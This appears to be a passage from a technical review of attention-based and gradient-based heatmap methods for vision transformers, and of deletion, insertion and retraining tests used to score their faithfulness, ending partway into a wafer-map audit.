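*An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) measures how similar the rows of the rollout matrix are in DINOv2-L, a self-supervised vision transformer with 24 layers. It uses a coefficient that is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when at least two have no overlap. For the matrix averaged over 512 images, the coefficient was 0.0022. If rollout described the network correctly, every token would end up with almost the same content, and a heatmap made from one token's row would look like one made from any other's.

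Averaging over images makes rows more alike, so the rows for a single image may differ more. Even so, DINOv2-L's patch tokens work well for labelling individual pixels, which would be impossible if the tokens had become interchangeable. Rola concludes that the parts of the model that rollout leaves out must keep the tokens distinct. DINOv2 also scales each branch by learned factors, so its true residual share is not one half.

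### Does the class token choose where to look?

*Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione, 2026) reports that in the deep layers of ImageNet-trained transformers, attention matrices turned into a few bright vertical lines because many tokens attended to the same few tokens. This gives some reason to doubt that the class token's query shapes its row of the matrix. People usually assume that it does when they read the row as a record of what the classifier looked for.

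One experiment tested whether patches attend to the same tokens by keeping only a fixed share of the columns in each attention matrix of DeiT-S, a larger relative of DeiT-Tiny. The columns kept were either one set for all queries or the best set for each query. In early layers, the separate sets retained much more attention. In the last layers, the difference was close to zero at every share tested, so the patches attended to nearly the same tokens. Those tokens still varied between images and heads.

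The result does not apply directly to heatmaps, because Herr and colleagues removed the class token's row and column before measuring. The last layer needs particular caution because the classification head reads only the class token, so the patches' rows in that layer have no effect on the prediction. Training adjusts the layer's query matrix only through the class token, and the patches' rows may agree simply because the loss does not depend on whether they differ.

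A second experiment, by Herr and colleagues, includes the class token. They trained small transformers from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes. In some, they replaced the query-key products in the last four layers with one learned score per token, so every query within a head, including the class token's, has the same attention row. Accuracy was 80.3%, compared with 80.1% for the ordinary network. Making the replacement in six or eight layers lowered accuracy to about 79%. A network can therefore classify well without a separate class-token query in its last layers, but this does not show that ordinary pretrained networks work that way.

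If the class token behaves like the patches, its attention row shows which tokens influence all the tokens, and a bright patch need not contain evidence for the class. Herr and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers used a few uninformative background patches to store information about the whole image. Attention to such a patch could strongly affect the prediction even though the patch's own pixels do not.

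Readers can check whether a map from their own model is specific to the class token by comparing the class token's attention row with the average patch row for the same image, which needs no extra forward pass. If the patches rank in nearly the same order in both rows, the map is not specific to the class token. The same check before and after fine-tuning would also show whether the class token has developed a more specialised query.

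### Gradient-weighted rollout

Gradients bring the class and the head into the map. Chefer and colleagues proposed the first widely used version in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), which combined gradients with LRP and removed negative contributions in each layer. Their later and simpler version uses gradients alone:

$$\tilde A^{(\ell)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left(\nabla A_h^{(\ell)}\right)^{+} \odot A_h^{(\ell)}, \qquad R = \tilde A^{(L)} \cdots \tilde A^{(1)}.$$

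Here $\nabla A_h^{(\ell)}$ is the gradient of one class score with respect to each attention weight, the plus sign replaces negative entries with zero, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Computing the map takes one forward pass, one backward pass from that class score, and then the same multiplication as in rollout.

The gradient depends on the value vectors, the later layers and the head, so it captures much of what plain rollout omits. The scratch and stain detectors from the earlier example would have different maps even though they share a frozen backbone. However, a patch that counts against the class receives zero, the same as an irrelevant patch. Taking the gradient of the margin instead of one class score would reflect the decision boundary better.

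The multiplication has little effect on the final map. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, computed the gradient-weighted attention of ViT-Base on 5,000 ImageNet images. The average entry was 0.00002, and only four of 2.3 billion entries reached 1. Products of entries this small are negligible, so the final map is almost the same as the sum of the class token's gradient-weighted rows over all layers. Cui and Fan also removed patches in the order given by the full map and in the order given by the sum, and the results were nearly identical.

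The method therefore barely traces indirect paths. If patch 1 affects the prediction by first passing information to patch 2, the method attributes most of the effect to patch 2. Cui and Fan also object to multiplying the weighted entries, because each is already a share of the class score and the product of two shares has no clear meaning. The gradient adds further error because it measures only the effect of a very small change.

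### Grad-CAM and RISE

Grad-CAM uses features instead of attention weights. Let $F_i^k$ be the $k$-th feature at position $i$ in a chosen layer with $Z$ positions. The method averages the gradient of the class score over positions to get one weight per feature, then adds up the weighted features:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial F_i^k}, \qquad M_i = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k F_i^k\right).$$

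Grad-CAM takes one forward and one backward pass, and its heatmap depends on both the class and the classification head. It suits Swin and many convolutional networks because their heads average the last feature map. Every position then has the same influence on the class score, apart from normalisation, so averaging the gradient over positions loses almost nothing. However, the heatmap's resolution is limited by the last feature map, which in Swin is only 2 by 2 for 64-pixel wafer maps.

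On a plain ViT, the features are the patch tokens arranged in their grid. The class token uses some of them more than others, so averaging the gradient over positions discards information about where the evidence was.

The choice of layer can also leave the map blank. The classification head doesn't use the patch tokens output by the last layer, so the gradient there is exactly zero. Researchers have to take the tokens from an earlier point, such as the input to the last layer. This may be why Jia and colleagues show a blank Grad-CAM map for their wafer ViT, though they attribute it to the architecture not being convolutional.

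RISE needs no access to the network's interior. It covers the image with random masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$, records the probability $p_c$ of the class for each masked copy, and averages the masks with these probabilities as weights:

$$S_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_c(x \odot M_i)\, M_{i,j}.$$

RISE gives a pixel a high score if the class remains probable when that pixel is visible. Jia and colleagues used 4,000 masks, each made by randomly switching the cells of an 8 by 8 grid on or off and smoothly enlarging the grid to the size of the image. RISE therefore takes 4,000 forward passes, compared with one for rollout, although the same passes provide maps for every class. Jia and colleagues treat RISE as an offline reference for auditing faster methods.

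On a 256-pixel photograph, each cell in a RISE mask is 32 pixels wide, much larger than a fine scratch. RISE also sets the masked areas to zero, so the map describes the network's response to images with dark patches.

The map is also less reliable when the classifier stays almost certain under nearly every mask, because all masks then receive similar weights. With 4,000 masks, chance differences in how often each cell was visible are then about as large as a real effect of three percentage points. Weighting the masks by the margin would make real effects easier to see in such cases.

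### Skipping layers and filtering heads

Several recent methods discard the early layers on the grounds that their attention is mostly noise. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) starts from the middle of the network. It treats the tokens entering each later layer as the input, computes a map from there to the output, and adds the maps together. Adding also keeps small values from shrinking to nearly zero over many layers, as they can with rollout-style multiplication. One rollout-style method produced almost empty maps on ViT-Base and did worse than random rankings.

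Mehri and colleagues tested three transformers, including one trained on bone X-rays, by removing and restoring patches and by comparing maps with object outlines. Skipping the first half of the layers and adding the rest gave the best results on almost every test when combined with DecompX, a method that also accounts for parts of the layer outside attention. However, this approach assigns credit to a token's position in the middle of the network, when the token may already contain information from other patches.

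A method that skips layers can also use attention weights alone. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication* applies rollout to a selected range of layers, then sends only the highest-ranked patches from a device to a server that classifies the image. Rollout over the selected layers identified useful patches more accurately than full rollout or last-layer attention, and it matched or exceeded gradient-weighted attention while needing only a single forward pass. Full rollout did worse than last-layer attention unless the device sent only a small fraction of the patches.

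Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *FocusViT*, combine gradients with layer skipping. For each layer they compute

$$C^{(\ell)} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h \left(A_h^{(\ell)} \odot \nabla A_h^{(\ell)}\right)^{+},$$

where $w_h$ is the head's share of the total absolute gradient in that layer. They add these maps from a starting layer that they choose by its insertion or deletion score on validation images. Their paper defines the gradient as that of the loss but elsewhere describes it as sensitivity to the class score. The sign matters here, because a classification loss falls when the correct class's score rises, and keeping the positive gradients of the loss would highlight the wrong patches.

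Ali and colleagues tested FocusViT in the setting most relevant to this report, using a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on five smaller datasets, including flowers, dogs and indoor scenes. They measured how well the map's scores predict the change in output when pixels are removed. FocusViT had the highest correlation on all five datasets and took about 12% longer than rollout. But its correlations ranged only from 0.03 to 0.16, where 1 would be perfect, and most of the other methods' correlations were below 0.04. Nishankar and colleagues found that this measure barely separates methods, so the ranking is weak evidence of faithfulness.

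*There is More to Attention* filters heads instead of layers. It computes a separate rollout for each head, then sets values at least $K$ standard deviations above that head's mean to 1 and the rest to 0. The final map is a sum of the heads' maps, weighted by each head's maximum value. A class-specific version multiplies attention by its gradient first.

The table shows the average scores on photographs of Mexican buildings. A lower deletion score and a higher insertion score are better.

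| Method | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.345 | 0.848 |
| Filtered rollout | 0.323 | 0.867 |
| Gradient-scaled rollout | 0.296 | 0.861 |
| Filtered, class-specific rollout | 0.282 | 0.878 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.414 | 0.820 |

Gradients improved the deletion score more than filtering did. All these differences are small compared with the variation between images (the deletion scores have standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.18). Filtering also leaves many patches tied at zero, so their order in a deletion test is arbitrary.

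### Choosing a method

To test whether pretrained attention matches the decision boundary, a researcher should start with a map made only from attention weights. If a gradient-weighted map does well, the reason may be the gradient rather than the attention. The other methods are useful as comparisons, and for explaining predictions when it doesn't matter whether the explanation comes from attention.

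| Method | Cost per image | Depends on class and head | Works on Swin | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer attention | 1 forward pass | No | No | Inspecting the class token's last update |
| Attention rollout | 1 forward pass | No | No | Testing attention across all layers |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Yes | No | Explaining one class score of a ViT |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Yes | Yes | Explaining Swin or a convolutional network |
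| RISE | About 4,000 forward passes | Yes | Yes | Checking the other maps offline |

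## How to score a map by removing and restoring parts of the image

If a heatmap ranks the patches correctly, hiding the brightest ones should weaken the prediction sooner than hiding any others. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) turned this idea into two scores, deletion and insertion, which most tests of heatmaps on image classifiers still use.

### Deletion and insertion step by step

To compute a deletion score for one image, a researcher

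1. runs the classifier on the intact image and notes the predicted class and its probability (the class stays fixed from here on, even if another class overtakes it);
2. sorts the pixels, or the patches of a vision transformer, from the highest map value to the lowest;
3. replaces the first group in this order with the fill, runs the classifier again and records the probability of the same class;
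4. repeats this with the next group, leaving the earlier groups replaced, until nothing of the image remains;
5. plots the probability against the fraction of the image removed and computes the area under the curve.

A low area means the probability fell early, so lower is better. Insertion starts from an image made only of fill, restores the highest-ranked groups first, and ends with the intact image. A good map makes the probability rise early, so a higher area is better. Researchers average each score over many images.

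Deletion removes the highest-ranked patches first to test whether they are necessary for the classifier's prediction, while insertion restores them first to test whether they are enough. With the same fill, insertion produces the same images as removing the lowest-ranked patches first, but in reverse order.

Suppose an image has four patches and the predicted class has a probability of 0.90. Removing the patches in the order given by one map lowers the probability to 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The trapezoid rule joins these points with straight lines, so each step contributes the average of its two ends multiplied by its width:

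$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac{0.90+0.50}{2}+\tfrac{0.50+0.20}{2}+\tfrac{0.20+0.10}{2}+\tfrac{0.10+0.10}{2}\right)=0.325.$$

A worse map of the same image ranks the important patches low, so they are removed late. Its curve runs 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.30, 0.10, and its score is 0.588. Removing two patches at a time would change the scores to 0.35 for the better map and 0.60 for this one, so scores computed with different step sizes are not directly comparable.

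### The blank-image problem

Both curves in the example end at 0.10, because the ranking makes no difference once every patch has been removed. Every deletion curve ends at the classifier's output on the filled image, and every insertion curve starts at that output. A softmax classifier's class probabilities sum to one for any input, including a black rectangle, and most of that probability can fall on one class.

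Suppose the classifier gives the blank image a probability of 0.85 for the class it predicted for the photograph. Removing patches in a good order might then give probabilities of 0.90, 0.60, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.85. Removing the most important patch first lowers the probability by a third, but each further removal makes the image more like the blank one, so the probability rises again. The deletion score is 0.731, which is worse than the bad ranking's 0.588. The insertion curve for the same map might be 0.85, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.90, which gives a score of 0.901 that looks excellent. Both scores are high mainly because of the blank image, and they would be high for most other rankings too.

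With two classes, as in the product-defect test, the problem is hard to avoid because the classifier must give the blank image a probability of at least 0.5 for one of them. A more basic problem with inspection tasks is that a classifier may call a part "fine" because it finds no defect, so there is no patch whose removal would take away the evidence. Deletion scores are more informative for parts the classifier calls defective.

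The problem can also distort comparisons between networks. A pretrained transformer and one trained from scratch may assign the same blank image to different classes, and their deletion scores would then differ even if their attention were equally faithful.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) gave an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 eight images made only of fill, and the model classified several of them with high confidence.

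Rescaling each curve to run from 1 to 0 does not help much when its end points are close together. In the example they differ by 0.05, so the low of 0.60 would be rescaled to −5. It is safer to classify the blank image first, which takes one forward pass, and report separately the photographs that the classifier assigns to the same class as the blank image. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score also helps if both use the same fill, because the two curves then have the same end points and a random ranking scores zero on average.

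### What to put in place of the removed pixels

Removed pixels are often set to zero, which can mean either of two colours. Most image networks receive normalised pixels, from which the software has subtracted the average colour of the training images. Setting a pixel to zero before this step makes it black, while setting it to zero afterwards gives it the average colour.

A solid fill also creates edges. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region restored to an empty canvas, which a classifier may take for a balloon. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the image, which softened these edges and raised the scores of every method. For deletion, they kept a constant fill because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings and the remaining coarse detail. Many later papers copy this combination, although it gives the two curves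 different blank images.

Blur removes fine texture but preserves large shapes, so it is a weak way to remove the evidence that a classifier uses when it relies on broad patterns. In the wafer-map test, replacing image regions with blur instead of zeros reversed the result of one comparison.

Picard and colleagues tested 11 fills, including noise, single colours, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. They used each fill to rank more than 15 explanation methods on a ResNet-50. The ranking by deletion score changed greatly with the fill, while the ranking by insertion score was steadier. They also measured how far each altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. Most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from it, which makes the steadier insertion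 ranking less reassuring. On a ViT, the deletion rankings were just as unstable, and the insertion rankings were less stable than on the ResNet.

Some of this instability would occur even in a very simple model. Take a linear classifier with the score $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Setting pixel $i$ to zero changes the score by $-w_i x_i$, while adding uniform noise between 0 and 1 changes it by $w_i/2$ on average. If two pixels have weights 1 and 3 and values 0.9 and 0.1, the first matters more with zeros (0.9 against 0.3) and the second matters more with noise (0.5 against 1.5). Picard and colleagues use this model to prove that different explanation methods are optimal for different fills. (Their proof puts the largest weights first under noise. Positive noise raises the score wherever a weight is positive, so the order that minimises the deletion score is in fact the reverse, but it still depends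 only on the weights.)

Large differences between methods can remain when the fill changes. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) scored three methods on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, by insertion minus deletion. Ra-NEM, their own method, trains a second network to produce maps that do well on the insertion and deletion curves. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one.

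| Method | Blur | Zeros | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.261 | 0.466 | 0.429 |
| RISE | 0.198 | 0.267 | 0.266 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.160 | 0.191 | 0.138 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, but the gap between RISE and integrated gradients shrinks from 0.128 with noise fill to 0.038 with blur fill. A difference of a few hundredths under one fill is therefore weak evidence that one map is more faithful than another.

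An ideal fill would remove the evidence and still leave an image that resembles the training data. Picard and colleagues found that existing fills that did better at one of these did worse at the other. They propose making a separate fill for each network by optimising an image until the features that enter the last layer are close to zero. This improved the trade-off, but a comparison of pretrained and from-scratch networks would then use different fill pixels for each.

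Generative models can fill a removed region with a realistic background, but the fill may restore the evidence the classifier relies on. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, a generative model will replace the removed snow with more snow.

The training-set median is a moderate choice because it lies within the normal range of pixel values and a few very bright images do not shift it. Picard and colleagues used a single median colour. If all the photographs show a part in the same position, a researcher can instead take the median at each pixel, which gives a picture of a typical part. Filling in pixels from this picture hides a scratch well, but the classifier will probably label the blank image "fine".

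A vision transformer offers another option, which is to leave the pixels alone and remove the patch from the attention computation. Before the softmax, the researcher sets every query's product with that patch's key to minus infinity. The patch then has a weight of zero, and the other weights in each row grow to make up the difference. If a head gave patch $j$ the weight $a_j$ and produced the output $o$, masking the patch changes that output by

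$$\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(o - v_j),$$

where $v_j$ is the patch's value vector. No artificial pixels enter the network, although it may still be unused to images with missing patches. The formula also shows that masking a patch with almost no attention usually has little effect, whereas a black square can attract attention that the original patch did not. Attention maps may therefore score somewhat better with attention masking than with a pixel fill. Convolutional networks have no attention to mask, so comparisons that include them still need a pixel fill.

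### A comparison of fills on breast MRI

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares four ways of removing image patches, using one medical classifier. The data were 1,022 MRI scans, each showing one breast and labelled no lesion, benign or malignant, with 792 used for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The classifier runs a pretrained vision transformer (DINOv3, a self-supervised model) on each slice of a scan, and a second transformer combines the slices. It classified 57% of the test scans correctly and separated malignant scans from the rest with an AUC of 0.81.

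The researchers removed patches in steps of 5% and averaged the deletion scores over the three classes. They tried four ways of removing a patch. The first two filled it with black or white, set at 10 standard deviations below and above the mean, which is outside the range of the test scans. The third filled it with the lowest value in the scan, and the fourth used attention masking. The table gives deletion scores for the class-specific maps, where lower is better.

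| Map | Black | White | Scan's minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-SAM multiplies attention by its gradient, GMAR uses gradients to weight the heads in a rollout, and HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradient over positions. GMAR had two variants with almost identical scores. (The paper gives GMAR 0.412 with attention masking here but about 0.445 in a later table, without explaining the difference.)

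With the black fill, no map did clearly better than a random ranking, and the scores were all close to one third. The blank-image problem is a likely explanation. The blank image's three class probabilities sum to one, so they average one third. If a few black patches brought the network close to its blank-image output, the order of the remaining patches would hardly matter and every map would score about one third. Poolpol and colleagues also attribute the result to images that differ too much from the training data.

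The scan's own minimum is also dark, but it occurs in real scans. Filling with it separated Grad-CAM from the random ranking by 0.153, nearly as much as attention masking did (0.176), while the black fill separated them by only 0.008. In this experiment, the extreme pixel values seem to have done more damage than pixel filling itself.

Poolpol and colleagues also asked whether gradient-based maps do better because they are more faithful or because they use the class. They made a class-agnostic version of each one by averaging its maps over the three classes, with absolute gradients in place of positive ones. For final-layer attention and rollout, which have no class information to begin with, they weighted each slice by the second transformer's attention to it. These are some of the results with attention masking:

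| Map | Uses the class | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | No | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Final-layer attention | No | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | No | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | Yes | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout, averaged | No | 0.409 | 0.537 |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM, averaged | No | 0.475 | 0.528 |

Both attention maps beat the random ranking, and their confidence intervals for deletion do not overlap with the random ranking's. On deletion, they also match or beat the class-specific versions of Grad-SAM, GMAR and HiResCAM. Only gradient-weighted rollout and Grad-CAM do much better, and they lose that lead when their class information is removed. Averaged Grad-CAM even does worse than plain attention. The averaged versions also treat negative gradients differently, so the loss of class information may not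 explain the whole drop. Still, the result is a good reason to compare attention with other class-agnostic maps before calling it unfaithful.

The results come from one task and one network of moderate accuracy. They cannot show what pretraining contributed, because the study had no network trained from scratch.

### What to compare a score with

A deletion score of 0.35 is no better than chance with the black fill in the MRI study, but close to the best result with attention masking. A score therefore needs to be compared with that of a random ranking, using the same network, images, fill and step size.

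Many published maps do not clearly pass this test. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, tested ten explanation methods on three vision transformers and three datasets. On the usual removal-based scores, a random ranking did about as well as several of the methods and better than some. In one photograph, removing the top 30% of the pixels lowered the probability by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were ranked by either of two real maps or at random.

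*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that removing scattered pixels leaves isolated specks unlike anything in a natural image, which lowers the output even if the pixels carried little information. Random removal does more of this damage than removal guided by a real map, which usually takes out connected regions. The random control for a patch-based map should therefore shuffle whole patches, not single pixels.

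The average map over all test images is a stricter control than a random ranking. Objects and defects often appear near the centre of the frame, so a fixed map that is bright in the middle can beat a random ranking without containing any information about the specific image. An attention map that scores no better than the average map does not explain individual predictions.

RISE, a black-box method, gives an idea of how high a good ranking can score. For four networks on 2,000 ImageNet images, *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports insertion scores of 0.44 to 0.55 for RISE and 0.12 to 0.23 for a random ranking. Sliding a patch over the image and recording the change in output scored worse than random on three of the four networks. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that insertion gives higher scores to spread-out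 maps like those of RISE because they bring in secondary evidence sooner. It treats deletion as the better measure because deletion starts from the real image.

RISE serves as a reference, but a map can score higher. Møller and colleagues found that RISE did poorly on a ViT and on ConvNeXt, perhaps because its smooth masks are less suited to networks that cut images into patches. On ConvNeXt with zeros, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 and RISE scored 0.267. An attention map that matches RISE on a transformer may therefore still be far from the best possible ranking.

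The last reference point is the variation between training runs. Scoring 1,000 images gives a precise average for one trained network, but another network trained with the same recipe and a different random seed may have a different average. Testing a claim about pretraining therefore requires several trained networks per recipe, and the difference between recipes should be large compared with the differences between seeds.

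### Other measures without retraining

Some papers report both orders of removal. Positive perturbation removes the highest-ranked pixels first, so a fast fall is good. Negative perturbation removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, so a slow fall is good. The two orders can give very different results. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, integrated gradients was the best method on three scores based on removing important pixels first and the worst on one based on removing unimportant pixels first.

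A researcher can also measure the share of the image that must be removed before the predicted class changes. This measure is closer to the decision boundary, because the class changes where the margin reaches zero. Møller and colleagues filled the removed parts with zeros and report shares of 17% for Ra-NEM, 24% for RISE and 31% for integrated gradients on ResNet-50, and 21%, 44% and 53% on ConvNeXt. The measure avoids the problem of saturated probabilities but not the blank-image problem, since the prediction may never change if the model assigns the blank image to the predicted class.

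Wu and colleagues proposed SaCo in 2024 as an alternative to cumulative removal. It divides the pixels into $K$ groups by rank and replaces one group at a time with the image's mean. Let $s_i$ be the sum of the map's values in group $i$ and $d_i$ the fall in probability when only that group is missing. Then

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)},$$

where $\sigma_{ij}$ is 1 if the higher-ranked group $i$ has at least as large an effect as group $j$, and −1 otherwise. $F$ runs from −1 to 1, like Kendall's $\tau$, but mistakes count for more when the map's values are far apart. Random maps scored close to zero, as they should.

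On ImageNet with ten groups, final-layer attention scored 0.18 and rollout, which combines attention across all layers, scored 0.25. Adding gradients raised these scores to 0.38 and 0.46, so gradients helped more than extra layers. The scores also depend on the number of groups: rollout scored 0.34 with five groups and 0.20 with twenty. They depend on the spacing of the map's values too, so squaring every value can change $F$ even though the ranking stays the same. Because SaCo removes one group at a time, it misses redundant evidence, such as two scratches in different groups.

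Faithfulness correlation is the correlation, across random sets of pixels, between the sum of a set's map values and the change in output when that set is removed. In the August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, the average correlations for 13 methods on eight networks were all between −0.07 and 0.09. The 11 methods that work on every network did not differ significantly from one another ($p = 0.57$).

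The settings explain much of this. Each set had 224 pixels, 0.4% of the image, and removing so few scattered pixels barely affects most predictions. Each image also had only 20 sets. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the scores for single images varied by 0.22 to 0.25, about as much as chance would produce. Averages over 1,000 images should be far more precise, so the largest values are probably not pure noise, but they follow no consistent pattern. For example, Grad-CAM averaged −0.045 on one transformer and 0.042 on another. More and larger sets might separate the methods better.

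The benchmark also included the faithfulness estimate, which removes pixels in ranked blocks and correlates each block's map values with the change in output. Attention rollout scored worst of the 13 methods on the plain ImageNet ViT, at −0.12, and RISE scored best, at 0.09. However, the differences between methods across networks were not significant after correction for multiple tests ($p = 0.055$), and Nishankar and colleagues treat the measure as inconclusive.

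### Removing pixels and retraining

When removing pixels lowers the network's output, the cause may be lost evidence or an altered image unlike those the network was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which tries to rule out the second cause. The researcher computes a map for every training and test image, replaces a fixed share of each image's pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, then trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls further than with a random ranking, the map gave high ranks to pixels that carry information about the label. The paper repeats the training five times for each method and share of pixels to average out chance differences between runs.

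ROAR tests the maps on a retrained network rather than the one that produced them, which is a serious drawback for explaining a decision. If the original classifier relied on the lighting at the edge of the frame and ROAR removes that edge, the new network can learn to use the scratches instead. Accuracy then stays high, and a faithful map gets a bad score. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes that ROAR tests which inputs matter for a model's accuracy, not for a particular prediction. ROAR is even less suitable for judging inherited attention, because retraining replaces the attention under test.

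Retraining also allows information to leak through the shape of the removed region. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, removing the pixels that a good map highlights removes the object, but the position of the hole still reveals the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained only on the removal masks from one explanation method reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes the result as a spurious correlation between mask and label, which hides how much information the removal destroyed.

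Rong and colleagues' solution, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the averaging equations for all of them together.

The ROAD paper ranks eight explanation methods with each procedure. Without retraining, filling the removed pixels with a constant gave unrelated rankings depending on whether the most or least important pixels were removed first (a rank correlation of 0.01). ROAD's fill raised that correlation to 0.58. It also made the rankings with and without retraining similar, with correlations of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. ROAD therefore skips retraining,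 so it tests the original network and takes 33 seconds to score one method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

A heatmap can score better under ROAD just because it is coarser. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) blurred finished heatmaps, or replaced each value with the highest one nearby, and scored them again. Neither change adds information about the classifier, yet in most comparisons the network's accuracy fell further, which counts as a better score. Attention maps have only one value per patch, so they may have the same advantage over finer maps. Averaging every map over the same patches before scoring would make the comparison fairer.

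## Attention trained from scratch: the wafer-map test

Jia and colleagues ran the first half of their audit on networks never trained on ImageNet. A wafer is a disc of silicon that holds many chips, called dies, and a wafer map records which dies failed testing. Rings, clusters and lines of failures can point to different production faults, so manufacturers want to sort the maps by pattern. The dataset, WM-811K, has 172,950 labelled maps in nine classes: eight failure patterns and "None", which is by far the largest.

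### The native-readout hypothesis

The audit tests what Jia and colleagues call the native-readout hypothesis, which says that the further a heatmap is from the mechanism the network uses to reach its decision, the less faithful it can be. They count attention rollout as close because it uses the weights that move information into the class token during prediction, and Grad-CAM as distant because it reconstructs importance from gradients, which play no part in computing the prediction. They also treat coarse maps as more distant than fine ones.

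The hypothesis predicts that rollout on a plain transformer will have better deletion and insertion scores than Grad-CAM on other networks, with every random seed and regardless of which network classifies best. Grad-CAM should suit Swin, as it does convolutional networks. The differences between networks should also shrink when RISE, which ignores their internal structure, is used on all of them.

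Rollout is only partly native in this sense, because it leaves out the value vectors, the feed-forward layers and the classification head. Jia and colleagues describe their scores as properties of the combination of network, explanation method and fill. They don't claim that a native map is the best available, that their ranking of methods holds everywhere, or that a map reveals the true cause of an individual prediction.

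### Networks, images and scoring

Jia and colleagues trained four architectures from random weights, three times each. One was ViT-Tiny, a small plain transformer with 12 layers of 3 attention heads each. The others were Swin-Tiny, DenseNet121 and ResNet18 with CBAM, an add-on that reweights a convolutional network's features. They kept all wafers from a production lot in the same data split, because wafers from one lot often share a defect that would otherwise leak from training into testing. They did not include a pretrained transformer for comparison because they considered large-scale pretraining impractical for small single-channel maps.

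The transformers trained for 67 to 97 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 28 to 36 for the convolutional networks, but were less accurate. One Swin run failed, with a balanced accuracy of 23%, and Jia and colleagues replaced it with a run from another seed. The variation they report between Swin runs therefore understates how unreliable training from scratch can be.

They scored 22 test maps per class for each trained network, which gives 198 maps per network and 594 per architecture. They removed pixels by setting them to zero, in 20 steps of 5%, and tracked the probability of the predicted class. Insertion started from an all-zero image.

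In this dataset, zero is the value of the background around the disc, so zero fill makes holes in the wafer map. Jia and colleagues chose it because it erases a die's state completely, but they accept that the holes can produce maps unlike those in the training data.

The blank-image problem is milder here than with two classes. If the network predicts the nine classes about equally often on the balanced test sample, the average deletion curve must end near 1/9 (0.11), even if the network is confident about the all-zero image.

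### Rollout on the plain transformer

The table gives the scores for ViT-Tiny with zero fill. Rollout appears twice because some comparisons used only one of the three trained networks.

| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.211 | 0.693 | Mean of three seeds |
| Final-layer attention | 0.367 | Not reported | Mean of three seeds |
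| Attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.689 | One seed |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.488 | One seed |
| Random pixels | 0.480 | 0.480 | One seed |
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.818 | One seed |

Rollout is far better than a random ranking, and the result is consistent across the three trained networks. Its deletion scores, where lower is better, were 0.221, 0.223 and 0.188, while final-layer attention scored between 0.340 and 0.401.

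The random ranking shuffled single pixels, whereas rollout scores whole patches. Removing 5% of the pixels at random leaves almost every patch mostly intact, but removing them in rollout's order takes out about 13 whole patches. A random ranking of whole patches could score higher or lower than 0.480.

### Swin and the convolutional networks

For the other three networks, Jia and colleagues used Grad-CAM on the last feature map. The deletion and insertion scores in this table are means over three seeds. The random and RISE scores come from one trained network per architecture. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the nine per-class accuracies.

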